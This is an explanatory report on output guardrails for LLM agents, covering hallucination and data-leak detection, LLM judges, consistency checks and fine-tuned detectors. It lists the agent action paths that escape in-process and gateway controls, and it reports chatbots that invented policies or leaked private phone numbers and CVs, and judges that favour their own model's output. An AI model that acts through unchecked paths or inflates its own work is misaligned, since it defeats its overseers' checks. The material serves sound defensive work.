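# Output Guardrails for LLM Agents: Detecting Hallucinations and Information Leaks

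## What an output guardrail checks in an LLM agent

An output guardrail checks what an LLM agent produces before a person or another computer system receives it, and can pass the output, change it or block it. A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text after being trained on a very large amount of it. An agent is an LLM connected to software that lets it look things up and take actions, such as cancelling a booking or sending an email. Developers use guardrails to catch many problems, including abusive language and insecure code. This report covers hallucinations, where the agent presents as fact something that is false or unsupported by its sources, and information leaks, where private or confidential information reaches someone who should not have it.

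A well-known case of an invented policy predates most of today's agents. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt was booking flights after a grandmother's death, and Air Canada's website chatbot answered that passengers could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The airline's policy page did not allow claims after travel. In the small-claims decision *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02.

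Between August and October 2026, a Spanish engineer whom the press identifies only as Fernando received at least eight calls and messages from strangers who wanted a pharmacy, a clinic or a bicycle shop. *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono la IA no* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini Flash had disclosed his private mobile number as the contact for several of these businesses, and that OpenAI's ChatGPT had done so in one case.

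Air Canada never explained to the tribunal how its chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have been an LLM, but the tribunal's reasoning applies to LLM agents too. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. The chatbot's answer linked to the correct policy, but this did not help the airline, because the tribunal saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. By July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), courts, regulators and insurers were making businesses pay for policies that their chatbots had made up.

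### The agent's loop and its exits

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026), a study of the controls that companies put on running agents, describes an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is ordinary software that passes text to the model, reads its output and carries out the actions specified in it. Claude Code and Gemini CLI, two AI coding tools, are harnesses.

Suppose a guest asks a hotel's agent to cancel a booking. The harness gives the model the guest's message, the hotel's instructions and a list of available tools. The model writes some reasoning (find the booking, then cancel it) and then a tool call. A tool call is a short piece of structured text that names a tool and its arguments, here the cancellation tool and a booking number. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model works from. The model reasons again and makes another call, this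 time about the refund, and the loop continues until the model writes a reply to the guest instead of a call. The whole sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls and tool results is the trajectory. An error anywhere in the trajectory, such as a misread refund status, can end up in a reply that reads well.

Suppose that the invented agent's reply contains the following four items.

| The reply to the guest | The hotel's records | Assessment |
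|---|---|---|
| The booking is cancelled | Tool log: cancellation completed | Correct |
| The hotel has paid a full refund | Tool log: 50% refund, pending | Wrong amount, wrong status |
| Policy allows free cancellation up to 24 hours before arrival | Policy document: 48 hours | Wrong |
| A phone number | The number belongs to another guest | Leak |

Text leaves an agent in tool-call arguments and messages to other agents, as well as in the final reply. Tool-call arguments go to other systems, some of them outside the organisation, and can include details such as the body of an email, the words of a web search or the amount of a refund. A check on the reply comes too late for these, because the email has been sent or the refund issued by the time the model writes to the guest. Messages to other agents can also spread errors. If the hotel's agent hands the accounts to a second agent and reports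 a full refund, the second agent may well treat that as a fact from the records.

It is easy to forget that some products show users the model's reasoning, which can mention the other guest even when the reply does not. Engineers and outside contractors may also read the logs months later, and a phone number in a log stays there until someone deletes it.

### How much of this existing controls inspect

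A check can only inspect what passes the point where it sits. Toyoda and colleagues listed 15 paths by which a model's decision can take effect, ranging from an ordinary call to a remote tool server to a background process that outlives the call that started it. They also listed eight arrangements of controls. One has no control, others put a gateway in front of the harness or a check inside it, and the last puts the control in the kernel, the core of the operating system. For each combination of path and arrangement, they worked out whether the action crosses the control.

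Among open-source packages, NeMo Guardrails lets developers program checks on a model's inputs and outputs, LlamaFirewall combines several security detectors, and Presidio finds and redacts sensitive data. Toyoda and colleagues place all three inside the agent's process, at the point where the harness dispatches a tool call. A control there checks five of the 15 paths: tools that run purely in memory, subprocesses that the harness launches, and tool-server calls over three kinds of connection. It covers delegation to another agent only if the second agent shares the same dispatcher or inherits the same settings. The remaining nine paths bypass it.

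Some of the nine matter a good deal for leaks. A harness's built-in file editor can write straight to disk without any dispatch for the control to inspect, so the other guest's phone number could land in a shared file unexamined. Code that the agent runs can open its own network connection. Adding a gateway helps with some paths, and a strict gateway arrangement blocks direct network connections altogether. But five paths escape every control short of the kernel, in any combination:

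- direct file and network operations by the harness
- traffic through a local helper program
- jobs that the agent hands to a scheduler
- background processes
- requests that a tool server sends back into the harness

A kernel-level control could in principle reach 13 of the 15 paths, but it is nearly useless for detecting hallucinations and information leaks because it records file names and network addresses, not content. For example, a file's name doesn't show whether the refund recorded in it is real or fabricated. An in-process control has a milder form of the same problem. According to *guardscope*, it receives the values of the arguments but not the tool's name or the session they belong to. The session matters because a phone number that is harmless in one guest's session is a leak in another's.

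These counts were only partly tested. Toyoda and colleagues ran a fixed script of 15 actions, with no live model, and compared each control's records with those of a separate sensor in the kernel. The results matched their predictions, but the script exercised only four of the 15 paths, and the findings for the other 11 come from analysis alone. They classified NeMo Guardrails, LlamaFirewall and Presidio from documentation. The in-process control they ran was the policy engine of a harness called Pi. It checked the tool calls, but file writes and direct network connections took effect without a check.

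Here, "checked" means only that the action passed through the control, which may still let a phone number through. Five of 15 is therefore best read as an upper limit on what such a package can catch among an agent's actions. The 15 paths do not include the final reply, which is not an action in this sense. The reply is probably the best-covered exit, since packages like NeMo Guardrails offer screening of the model's output as standard. Coverage of tool calls is partial, coverage of messages between agents depends on how the agents are connected, and a log that the harness writes directly to disk presumably gets no check.

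### Hallucination

*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) starts from the common definition of a hallucination as plausible but nonfactual content, which is too loose for building a check because it leaves open what the content has to agree with. Faithfulness is agreement with the sources the agent received, and factuality is agreement with the world. A reply can easily have one without the other. If the hotel changed its policy this morning and the agent accurately quotes yesterday's document, the reply is faithful but false. If the agent adds from its training that the hotel is next to the station, and it is, the reply is factual but not faithful.

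Cossio also separates intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the input, from extrinsic ones, which conflict with the training data or with reality. For example, a summary contains an intrinsic hallucination if it says the US drug regulator rejected the first Ebola vaccine when the source article says the regulator approved it in 2019. A guardrail that has only the source can't check a claim (one statement that can be checked separately) against reality, so a slightly different distinction is more useful, between claims the source contradicts and claims it merely doesn't support. In the hotel example, the reply's 24 hours contradict the policy's 48. If the reply had promised free early check-in, which the policy doesn't mention, that claim would be unsupported but might still be true.

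This report's definition of hallucination includes unsupported claims, although a strict check will annoy people by flagging some that are correct. A check that has only the source cannot distinguish a correct guess from a false one, and the customer who relies on the guess bears the risk. Moffatt's case was easier because the chatbot's answer contradicted a page the airline had already written, so a check with access to that page could have caught the error.

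Cossio thinks that even better models would still need these checks, and relies on a proof from *Hallucination is Inevitable*. In the proof, a function f gives the single correct output f(s) for every input text s, and h[i] is the model after training stage i. The model hallucinates with respect to f if, at every stage i, there is at least one input s for which h[i](s) ≠ f(s).

The proof then uses diagonalisation, a standard technique from the theory of computation. All the states of all the models are listed as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible inputs as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The function f is defined so that f(sᵢ) differs from hᵢ(sᵢ) for every i, so every state gets at least one input wrong. In a variant, f(sᵢ) differs from the outputs of all the states from h₀ to hᵢ, which makes every state wrong on infinitely many inputs. As a corollary, no computable LLM can eliminate hallucination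 on its own, and Cossio concludes that outside aids such as guardrails, knowledge bases and human control are indispensable where safety is at stake.

The proof is valid, but it supports a weaker claim than that. Its function f is constructed so that every model on the list gets it wrong, which doesn't show how often a model will misreport a hotel refund. Estimating that rate requires measurement, the approach taken by public trackers such as Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard. A guardrail that is itself an LLM is also computable, so the proof applies to it too. The better reason for a separate check is that it can compare the finished reply with the tool log, line by line, after the agent has misread the log.

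### Information leaks

Whether sharing information is a leak depends on who receives it. Sending the other guest's phone number to a stranger is a leak, but showing it on the receptionist's screen is not. Much of what leaks is personal data, which is information that identifies a person or relates to an identifiable one (engineers often call it PII, for personally identifiable information). Passwords, access keys and business secrets can also leak. Under contextual integrity, a theory of privacy, a flow of information is proper if it fits the norms of the setting the information came from.

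A check designed to find hallucinations can therefore miss leaks. It tests whether the records support the output, and the other guest's number matches the records exactly. Stronger support makes it more likely that the number is real and that its owner would object to its disclosure. An agent needs both kinds of check, since passing one is not evidence of passing the other.

Fernando's case is hard to classify as either a hallucination or a leak. Google attributed it to a possible hallucination, according to Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number*, which summarises the original Spanish reporting. An ordinary web search for the number found nothing. Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, thinks the number may once have appeared on commercial web pages and entered the systems' data from there. Fernando has had the line only since 2021 and suspects a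 company used it before him. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor at the Polytechnic University of Valencia, suggests the models may have made the number up. Language models do not generate digits completely at random, so certain sequences can recur.

If Hernández-Orallo is right, nothing leaked from a database, but strangers still obtained a private man's number. Some of them sent him private information. One woman described the gynaecological treatment she wanted and included her name and photograph. A guardrail that compared the number with the pharmacy's real contact details would catch the error wherever the number came from. A check that only recognises the format of a phone number would do worse, because it would flag every genuine business number along with Fernando's.

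The OECD incident record *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025) covers a similar case, in which another assistant gave out a private individual's number. The OECD's *Kimi AI Model Leaks User Resume Data, Causing Privacy Breach in China* (2026) reports a purer example of a leak, if the account is accurate. During a routine task, the Kimi model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI showed one user another user's CV, with name, phone number and work history. An AI system generated the text of that entry, so it deserves some caution. The entry lists a failure to keep users' sessions apart as a possible cause. Every word on a CV leaked this way may be true, so a check can catch the leak only if it has information about whose data this is and who is about to read it.

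### How a check is made and what evidence it receives

Discussions of guardrails often list three approaches: prompted judges, fine-tuned detectors and evidence-grounded checks. The list is handy but runs two separate choices together.

A checker can be a prompted judge, a fine-tuned detector or ordinary code. A prompted judge is a general language model that has had no further training for the job and follows instructions, for example to look for statements in the reply that the hotel's policy does not support. A fine-tuned detector is a model, often a small one, that developers have trained further on labelled examples of one kind of fault. A few lines of code are enough for some checks, such as comparing the refund amount in a reply with the amount in the log.

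The other choice is what the checker receives. It may get only the reply, or it may also get documents, records or tool results to compare the reply with, which makes it evidence-grounded. Both prompted judges and fine-tuned detectors can be evidence-grounded, and real systems often combine the two.

The problems a checker can catch in the hotel reply depend on the evidence it has. The reply alone is polite and consistent, so a checker might notice the phone number but cannot know that the refund is wrong. With the policy document, it can catch the error about the 24 hours, and with the tool log, it can catch the refund error as well. To establish the leak, it needs a record of whose number this is and who the guest is. This is true whether the checker was prompted or trained, though that choice affects other things, such as cost, speed, and behaviour on text unlike the training examples.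 Comparing a fine-tuned detector that has documents with a prompted judge that lacks them therefore tests both choices at once, and the result cannot be credited to the training alone.

Checking a reply is also different from helping the agent write a better one. The hotel can instruct its agent never to mention other guests, train it on good replies, or give it the policy document before it writes, which is known as retrieval-augmented generation. These measures may reduce the number of faults, while a guardrail checks the particular reply that is about to go out, so the hotel can block it, redact the number or pass the case to a member of staff. The two kinds of measure work well together, and the agent and the guardrail can use the same policy document.

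### Measuring a check

In another invented example, human reviewers have sorted 1,000 replies into 100 faulty and 900 sound ones. A check then runs on all of them.

| | Check flags it | Check passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty replies | 80 (true positives, TP) | 20 (false negatives, FN) | 100 |
| Sound replies | 90 (false positives, FP) | 810 (true negatives, TN) | 900 |

The usual measures all come from these four counts:

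- Recall, the share of faulty outputs that the check flags: TP / (TP + FN) = 80 / 100 = 0.80
- Precision, the share of flagged outputs that are faulty: TP / (TP + FP) = 80 / 170 ≈ 0.47
- False alarm rate, the share of sound outputs that the check flags: FP / (FP + TN) = 90 / 900 = 0.10
- Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty outputs flagged and the share of sound outputs passed: ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)] = ½ × (0.80 + 0.90) = 0.85
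- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 160 / 270 ≈ 0.59

The list omits accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, because a check that never flags anything would score 0.90 on it, higher than this check's 0.89.

The measures also react differently when faults become rarer. If the hotel improves its agent so that only 10 replies in 1,000 are faulty, and the check keeps the same recall and false alarm rate, it will flag 8 faulty replies and 99 sound ones. Balanced accuracy is still 0.85, but precision drops to about 0.07 and F1 to about 0.14, and more than nine in ten alarms are false. Many test sets contain a far higher share of faults than live traffic does, so precision measured on such a set is a poor guide to precision in a working hotel. Recall and the false alarm rate carry over better to live traffic, provided that the faults are of a similar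 kind.

A check's score also depends on whether it is graded on whole replies or on individual claims. If the unit is the whole reply, a check that flags the hotel's correct statement about the cancellation and misses everything else is still counted as correct, because the reply was faulty. Grading each claim separately reveals the mistake but requires far more labelling.

Many checkers produce a score instead of a yes or no, and the operator picks the threshold above which a score raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more faults and causes more false alarms. The ROC curve (short for receiver operating characteristic) plots recall against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold, and ROC AUC is the area under that curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen faulty output scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting half:

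ROC AUC = P(score of faulty > score of sound) + ½ × P(the scores are equal)

Suppose a checker scores two faulty outputs at 0.9 and 0.4 and three sound ones at 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. There are six pairs of one faulty and one sound output, and the faulty output scores higher in five of them, so the ROC AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. ROC AUC is convenient for comparing checkers because it doesn't require a threshold. But a hotel has to choose a threshold, and if it can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of sound replies, it needs to know the recall at that false alarm rate, which can differ a lot between two checkers with the same AUC.

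## Asking a language model to judge an answer

A prompted judge is the quickest output guardrail to build. It needs no labelled training data, so a developer can write one in an afternoon and change what it looks for by editing a few lines of the prompt. But those edits can also have unintended effects on which replies the guardrail stops.

### From instructions to a decision

*Play Favorites* (2025), a study of bias in LLM judges, uses a typical prompt. The prompt gives the judge a task, its context and a candidate answer. It defines an answer as unfaithful if it clearly contradicts the context, or if it goes beyond the context when the task called for an answer based on it. The judge must explain its reasoning and then pick one of five verdicts, from "none is faithful" to "all is faithful".

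For the hotel's reply, the context would be the policy document, the tool log and the booking records. The cancellation and the other guest's phone number match these sources, but the refund and the cancellation deadline don't, so "approximately half is faithful" would be a reasonable verdict.

Ordinary code then turns the verdict into an action. It might map the five verdicts to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 and block any reply that scores below a threshold. A threshold of 1 blocks every reply in which the judge detects a fault, while a threshold of 0.5 would allow this reply despite its refund error.

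The code also has to handle verdicts it can't read. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judges with human reviewers in seven languages. Its parser recovered every verdict from Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 63% of those from Phi-4-mini, a small model. An operator has to decide in advance whether an unreadable verdict blocks the reply or lets it through.

Asking these judges to explain their verdicts did not consistently make them agree more with the human reviewers. Some explanations were consistent with the judge's verdict even when the reviewers disagreed with it. A sensible explanation in the log is therefore weak evidence that the verdict is right.

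### What the judge counts as a fault

The most important line in the prompt is probably the one that defines what counts as a fault. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) had three small models answer 300 general-knowledge questions, for 900 answers in total. A person labelled each answer as factually correct or incorrect, looking up facts when the dataset's short reference answer wasn't enough to decide. Seven language-model judges then labelled the same answers under different prompts.

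One prompt asked whether the reference supported the answer. Another told the judge to flag only contradictions and false specific claims. The measure of agreement was Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A second person labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first at a kappa of 0.808.

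| Judge, on the 300 answers by Llama-3-8B | Prompt | κ | False alarms | Missed faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Supported by the reference | 0.306 | 110 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | Factually correct | 0.779 | 20 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Supported by the reference | 0.712 | 27 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Factually correct | 0.764 | 17 | 18 |

Many of the false alarms came from correct answers that added a true detail missing from the reference. When Valjakka and colleagues removed these details, the false alarm rate under the first prompt fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, they also varied the prompt's criterion and layout separately, and only the criterion made a detectable difference.

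The strict criterion may still be right for a hotel. Valjakka and colleagues limit their argument to open questions, and accept that faithfulness is often the right target when an answer is supposed to come from supplied documents. But the developer has to choose the criterion and write it down. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 interpret the same prompt so differently that replacing the judge model may otherwise change what counts as a fault without anyone noticing.

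A zero-shot prompt gives instructions but no worked examples, and a few-shot prompt adds a few examples. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on 600 answers to very hard exam questions. Accuracy averaged 96.5% and barely changed between a minimal prompt and a long one with detailed rules and examples. Passing a wrong answer accounted for 81.3% of the judges' errors with the minimal prompt but only 52.4% with the long one, so the long prompt led to fewer missed faults but more false alarms. Because the long prompt added both rules and examples, the experiment doesn't show which of them made the judges stricter.

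The 96.5% is not good evidence of how a judge would perform in live use, because each judge was given the correct answer, which a guardrail rarely has. Also, for 553 of the 600 items, the "true" label was simply the verdict that at least 90% of the tested judge designs shared.

### Whole replies and separate claims

A judge can read the whole reply and give one verdict, or software can split the reply into claims and ask the judge about each. One verdict needs only one call to the model, but the judge can easily miss a single error in a long reply. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports results on RAGTruth, a dataset of LLM responses in which people marked the hallucinations. A checker the paper lists as pplx caught 57% of the responses with one marked error and 96% of those with three or more.

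Checking claims separately also shows the hotel which statement is wrong, so it can correct the refund and keep the rest. On the other hand, the splitting is itself a job for a language model, and a claim such as "the refund is complete" means little without the booking it refers to. False alarms also accumulate. Suppose the judge wrongly flags a sound claim with probability a, independently each time, and one flagged claim is enough to stop the reply. For a sound reply with n claims,

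P(false alarm) = 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

A judge that wrongly flags 2% of sound claims (a = 0.02) would hold back about 33% of sound replies that contain 20 claims.

### Asking the same question many times

Sometimes there is no document to compare an answer with. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, proposed using the model's consistency instead. If a model has learned a fact, its answers to the same question should mostly agree, while invented details should vary from one answer to the next. The version that worked best has four steps:

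1. Split the answer under test into sentences.
2. Put the same question to the same model N more times, with enough randomness that the answers can differ.
3. For each sentence and each new answer, ask a language model whether the new answer supports the sentence. "Yes" scores 0, "no" scores 1 and anything else scores 0.5.
4. Average the scores for each sentence, and flag sentences with a high average.

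If xᵢⁿ is the score of sentence i against new answer n, the formula is

S(i) = (1/N) × (xᵢ¹ + xᵢ² + … + xᵢᴺ)

Suppose an agent without the policy document tells a guest that free cancellation ends 24 hours before arrival. Five more answers give 48, 24, 72, 24 and 48 hours. Three of the five don't support the original sentence, so S = 3/5 = 0.6, and a threshold of 0.5 would flag the sentence.

Now suppose all five say 24 hours. Every x is 0, so S = 0, the same score as a true sentence that the model repeats every time. More generally, let p be the probability that a new answer supports the sentence. If the judge in step 3 makes no mistakes and always answers yes or no, the expected score is 1 − p whether or not the sentence is true. Drawing more answers gives a better estimate of p but doesn't help detect an error the model makes every time. Conversely, a true detail that most of the new answers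 leave out gets a high score.

Agents are especially prone to repeating errors. If the agent misread the refund log early in its trajectory, new replies written from that trajectory will probably all promise a full refund. Rerunning the whole trajectory might expose the mistake, but it would also cancel the booking a second time.

Manakul and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT on 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3, mostly about people, with 20 extra answers for each. Human annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The score was the area under the precision-recall curve, on which random guessing scores about the share of faulty sentences. SelfCheckGPT scored 93.4, against 73.0 for guessing. On the harder task of finding completely wrong sentences in passages that weren't entirely invented, it scored 53.2, against 29.7 for guessing.

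Replacing the 20 extra answers with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article raised the harder score to 65.3. Consistency checks are therefore best kept for cases where no relevant paragraph of evidence exists.

### Follow-up questions and instructions

Self-verification is a related method in which the model checks its own draft. It turns each claim into a question, such as "How long before arrival does free cancellation end?", answers the question without seeing the draft, and compares the answer with the claim. If the model could see the draft, it might copy its own mistake.

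SelfCheckGPT includes a variant of this that uses multiple-choice questions. One system writes a question about a sentence, and another answers it first from the original response and then from each of the extra responses. If m of the extra responses lead to the same choice as the original and k lead to a different one, the basic score for that question is k / (m + k). On the easier of the two tests, the variant reached 84.3, well below the 93.4 from asking whether each extra response supports the sentence, perhaps because writing good questions is one more step that can go wrong.

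Follow-up questions answered from memory have the same weakness as repeated sampling. A model that has learned the wrong deadline will give it again. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) tested 14 models and found that those that hallucinate less tend to locate hallucinations more accurately. Models that hallucinate more are therefore likely to be worse at checking their own answers.

Using a second model as the judge helps less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same wrong answer, and that they particularly overrated models from their own provider. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that mixing model families made errors less correlated but did not eliminate shared errors. Using the hotel's policy document to answer the follow-up questions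 would help more, and would turn self-verification into a check against evidence.

A much simpler measure is to tell the agent to use only its sources. Any claim the sources don't support then counts as a fault, but nothing enforces the instruction. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes the AI company Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard, where models are told to summarize a passage using only the information in it. For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) chose difficult passages from that leaderboard and had people check the models' summaries. They found unwanted hallucinations in 39% of the summaries by GPT-4o and 74% of those by Command-R, another language model. There was no comparison group without the instruction, so these figures don't show how much it helped, but they do show that many hallucinations remained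 for a guardrail to catch.

### Judges against fine-tuned detectors

Tamber and colleagues, several of them at Vectara, compared fine-tuned detectors with zero-shot judges on four datasets of summaries that people had checked against the source text. AggreFact has summaries from systems older than ChatGPT, RAGTruth has summaries from models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, and TofuEval has summaries of meetings. FaithBench has ten summaries of each of 75 articles. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent, on which guessing scores 50.

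| Checker | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, judging whole summaries | 80.4 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 62.5 | 77.4 |
| o3-mini-high, judging whole summaries | 82.1 | 79.8 | 69.2 | 68.8 | 75.0 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck, fine-tuned, whole summaries | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 | 73.5 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open, fine-tuned, separate claims | 73.2 | 67.7 | 60.9 | 66.7 | 67.1 |

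GPT-4o had the highest average, 77.4%, and the best fine-tuned detector came within four points of it. The advantage of prompting depends heavily on model size. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters averaged between 58.2% and 67.8% as a judge, depending on the prompt. Vectara's own detector, HHEM-2.1-Open, which has 110 million parameters, matched the upper end of that range.

Splitting summaries into claims had no consistent effect. It raised the average of one small detector, MiniCheck-Roberta-L, from 62.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the average of the larger Bespoke-MiniCheck from 73.5% to 71.2%. The judges' results can't show whether splitting helps, because the judges used one prompt for claims and different prompts for whole summaries.

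The best zero-shot judge on FaithBench was o3-mini-high, a reasoning model from OpenAI, with a balanced accuracy of 68.8%. Tamber and colleagues then added human-annotated examples to its prompt, a method they call FaithJudge. For each summary under test, the examples were the other nine summaries of the same article, with the hallucinated passages marked and classified. Balanced accuracy rose to 84.0%. The judge flagged 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations (81%) and 27 of the 203 sound ones (13%). In the earlier example of 1,000 hotel replies, where one in ten is faulty, a judge with those rates would still raise about 120 false alarms while catching about 81 faulty replies.

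When a guest asks a new question, a live system doesn't have nine other annotated answers to the same question, based on the same documents. A hotel might approximate this for its most common questions by keeping reviewed answers about each policy, but the 84.0% is weak evidence of how well the judge would do on other questions.

The low scores without examples, by contrast, understate how well detectors do on ordinary traffic. Bao and colleagues built FaithBench from articles whose summaries five detectors disagreed on most, reasoning that human effort is wasted on obvious hallucinations. Those detectors included HHEM-2.1-Open, TrueTeacher and GPT-4o as a judge, all of which Tamber and colleagues later tested on FaithBench. The selection probably lowered the scores of these three in particular, and it makes FaithBench harder than ordinary traffic for every detector. FaithBench shows how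 detectors do on difficult cases, and the other three datasets are a better guide to typical ones.

The human labels are imperfect too. FaithBench's annotators worked alone at first, and their agreement was in some cases no better than chance until they discussed their differences. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) re-examined cases in two older datasets where a judge disagreed with the original label. With the corrected labels, a Gemini judge's accuracy on one dataset rose by 8.5 points to 96.2%. This procedure somewhat overstates the judges' accuracy, because nobody rechecks cases where the judge and the label made the same mistake.

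GPT-4o and o3-mini are both old models, and newer judges may do better. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* reports that GPT-6 Sol reached 79% balanced accuracy on the RAGTruth task of describing a business from structured data. The pplx checker scored 86% on the same items. Tamber and colleagues had measured o3-mini-high at 75.1% without examples on their own selection from that task. The selections and prompts differ, so the comparison with o3-mini-high is rough, but it gives no sign that a newer general model has solved the problem.

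### Biases towards length and towards a model's own work

Judges tend to favour long answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 620 questions from practising doctors and then ranked all eight answers to each question. An answer twice as long placed 1.31 positions higher on average, after allowing for which model wrote it. In *PRIMEAPE*, ten of the twelve judges favoured longer answers more often than human reviewers did, so better content may not fully explain the preference.

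*Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of its five judges preferred longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. In all of these studies the judges compared answers, whereas a guardrail usually passes or fails one reply at a time, so the preference for length may not be as strong there. If it does carry over, the guardrail would favor longer replies even though they contain more claims that could be false.

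Ansari and colleagues also measured whether judges favour their own model's answers. To separate favouritism from real quality, they compared the ranks that different judges gave to the same answer:

rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

If the other judges rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the bias is +2. The bias averaged +1.22 positions across the eight judges, with +2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, +0.97 for Claude Opus 5 and +0.68 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The names of the models that wrote the answers were hidden, and revealing them reduced the bias slightly. The review by physicians is incomplete, so these figures establish that the judges disagree, but not that the other judges are closer to the truth.

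Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided that problem by using criteria that a program can verify, such as whether code passes a test. Their measure suits guardrails well, because it concerns missed faults:

self-preference ratio = miss rate on the judge's own outputs / average miss rate on outputs of unrelated models

The miss rate is the share of failed criteria that the judge marks as met. On programming problems, most judges had a ratio significantly above 1. GPT-5's ratio was about 20, even though 97% of its verdicts were correct. On simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, only two of the twelve judges showed a statistically clear effect.

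Some of this apparent self-preference can be explained by the judge's inability to solve the problem. A model that can't solve a problem will write a wrong answer and will also fail to recognise wrong answers, whoever wrote them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) compared each judge's votes on its own answers with its votes on another model's, and only 51% of the examples behind earlier findings remained statistically significant. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as judges of selections from a shared list of story constraints, which carry no writing style. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know the source, but labelling a selection as the judge's own work raised its score, whether or not the label was true.

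The hotel's wrong refund gets through whether the judge favours the agent or shares its weakness. Sensible precautions are to use a judge from a different model family than the agent and to leave the agent's name out of the prompt. A panel of judges is more expensive, and the results are mixed. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. On FaithBench, however, the best panel Tamber and colleagues tried scored 80.7%, while o3-mini-high alone scored 84.0%.

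## Training a model to detect unsupported claims

A fine-tuned detector learns what counts as a fault from examples, rather than from instructions as a prompted judge does. Developers collect thousands of pairs of a source text and a claim, label each pair as supported or unsupported, and adjust a model's parameters until its verdicts match the labels. Nobody can then change the definition by editing a prompt, even to correct it. Many of a detector's weaknesses come from its examples, and other language models wrote most of the examples used to train the detectors described here.

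### Does the source support the claim?

Well before ChatGPT, researchers were studying whether a source supports a claim, a problem they call textual entailment. A source entails a claim if a person who read the source would conclude that the claim is true. The usual datasets label each claim "entailment", "contradiction" or, if the source neither supports nor contradicts it, "neutral". Detectors often merge "contradiction" and "neutral" into "unsupported".

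A detector of this kind reads the source and the claim together and returns p, its estimate of the probability that the source supports the claim. During training, a formula called the cross-entropy loss compares p with the label y, which is 1 for a supported claim and 0 for an unsupported one. Over N pairs,

L = −(1/N) × Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

Suppose the tool log shows a pending refund of 50% and the claim is that the hotel has paid in full, so y = 0. The loss for this pair is −log(0.1), or about 2.30, if the detector returns p = 0.9, but only about 0.11 if it returns p = 0.1. Training changes the parameters to lower the average loss, so confident mistakes have the most influence.

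Detectors often use a threshold of 0.5 and flag any claim with a lower p. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced small detectors of the same name, reports that most such detectors return scores close to 0 or 1, so small changes to the threshold have little effect.

When there are several documents, MiniCheck checks the claim against each one separately and counts it as supported if any one of them supports it. This works badly for a claim like "you will get half your money back because you cancelled the day before arrival", which needs both the booking record and the policy. A developer can join the documents into one source, although this proved unnecessary on MiniCheck's test data.

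### MiniCheck and the removal of evidence

Models trained only on entailment datasets were poor hallucination detectors. The MiniCheck paper tested several on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of datasets in which people labelled whether a document supports a claim. Most of the claims come from language models. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50%. Google's Flan-T5 averaged 61.4% after training on 163,000 pairs from the entailment dataset ANLI, and a much larger model trained on 1.7 million entailment pairs scored 61.0%.

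A sentence from an LLM often contains several facts, and the evidence for them may be scattered. In one of the paper's examples, a summary says some airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, "but experts disagree". The expert in the source interview disagrees with the airlines about labour but agrees with them about weather. The source therefore supports three of the sentence's four facts, but not the claim that experts disagree about weather.

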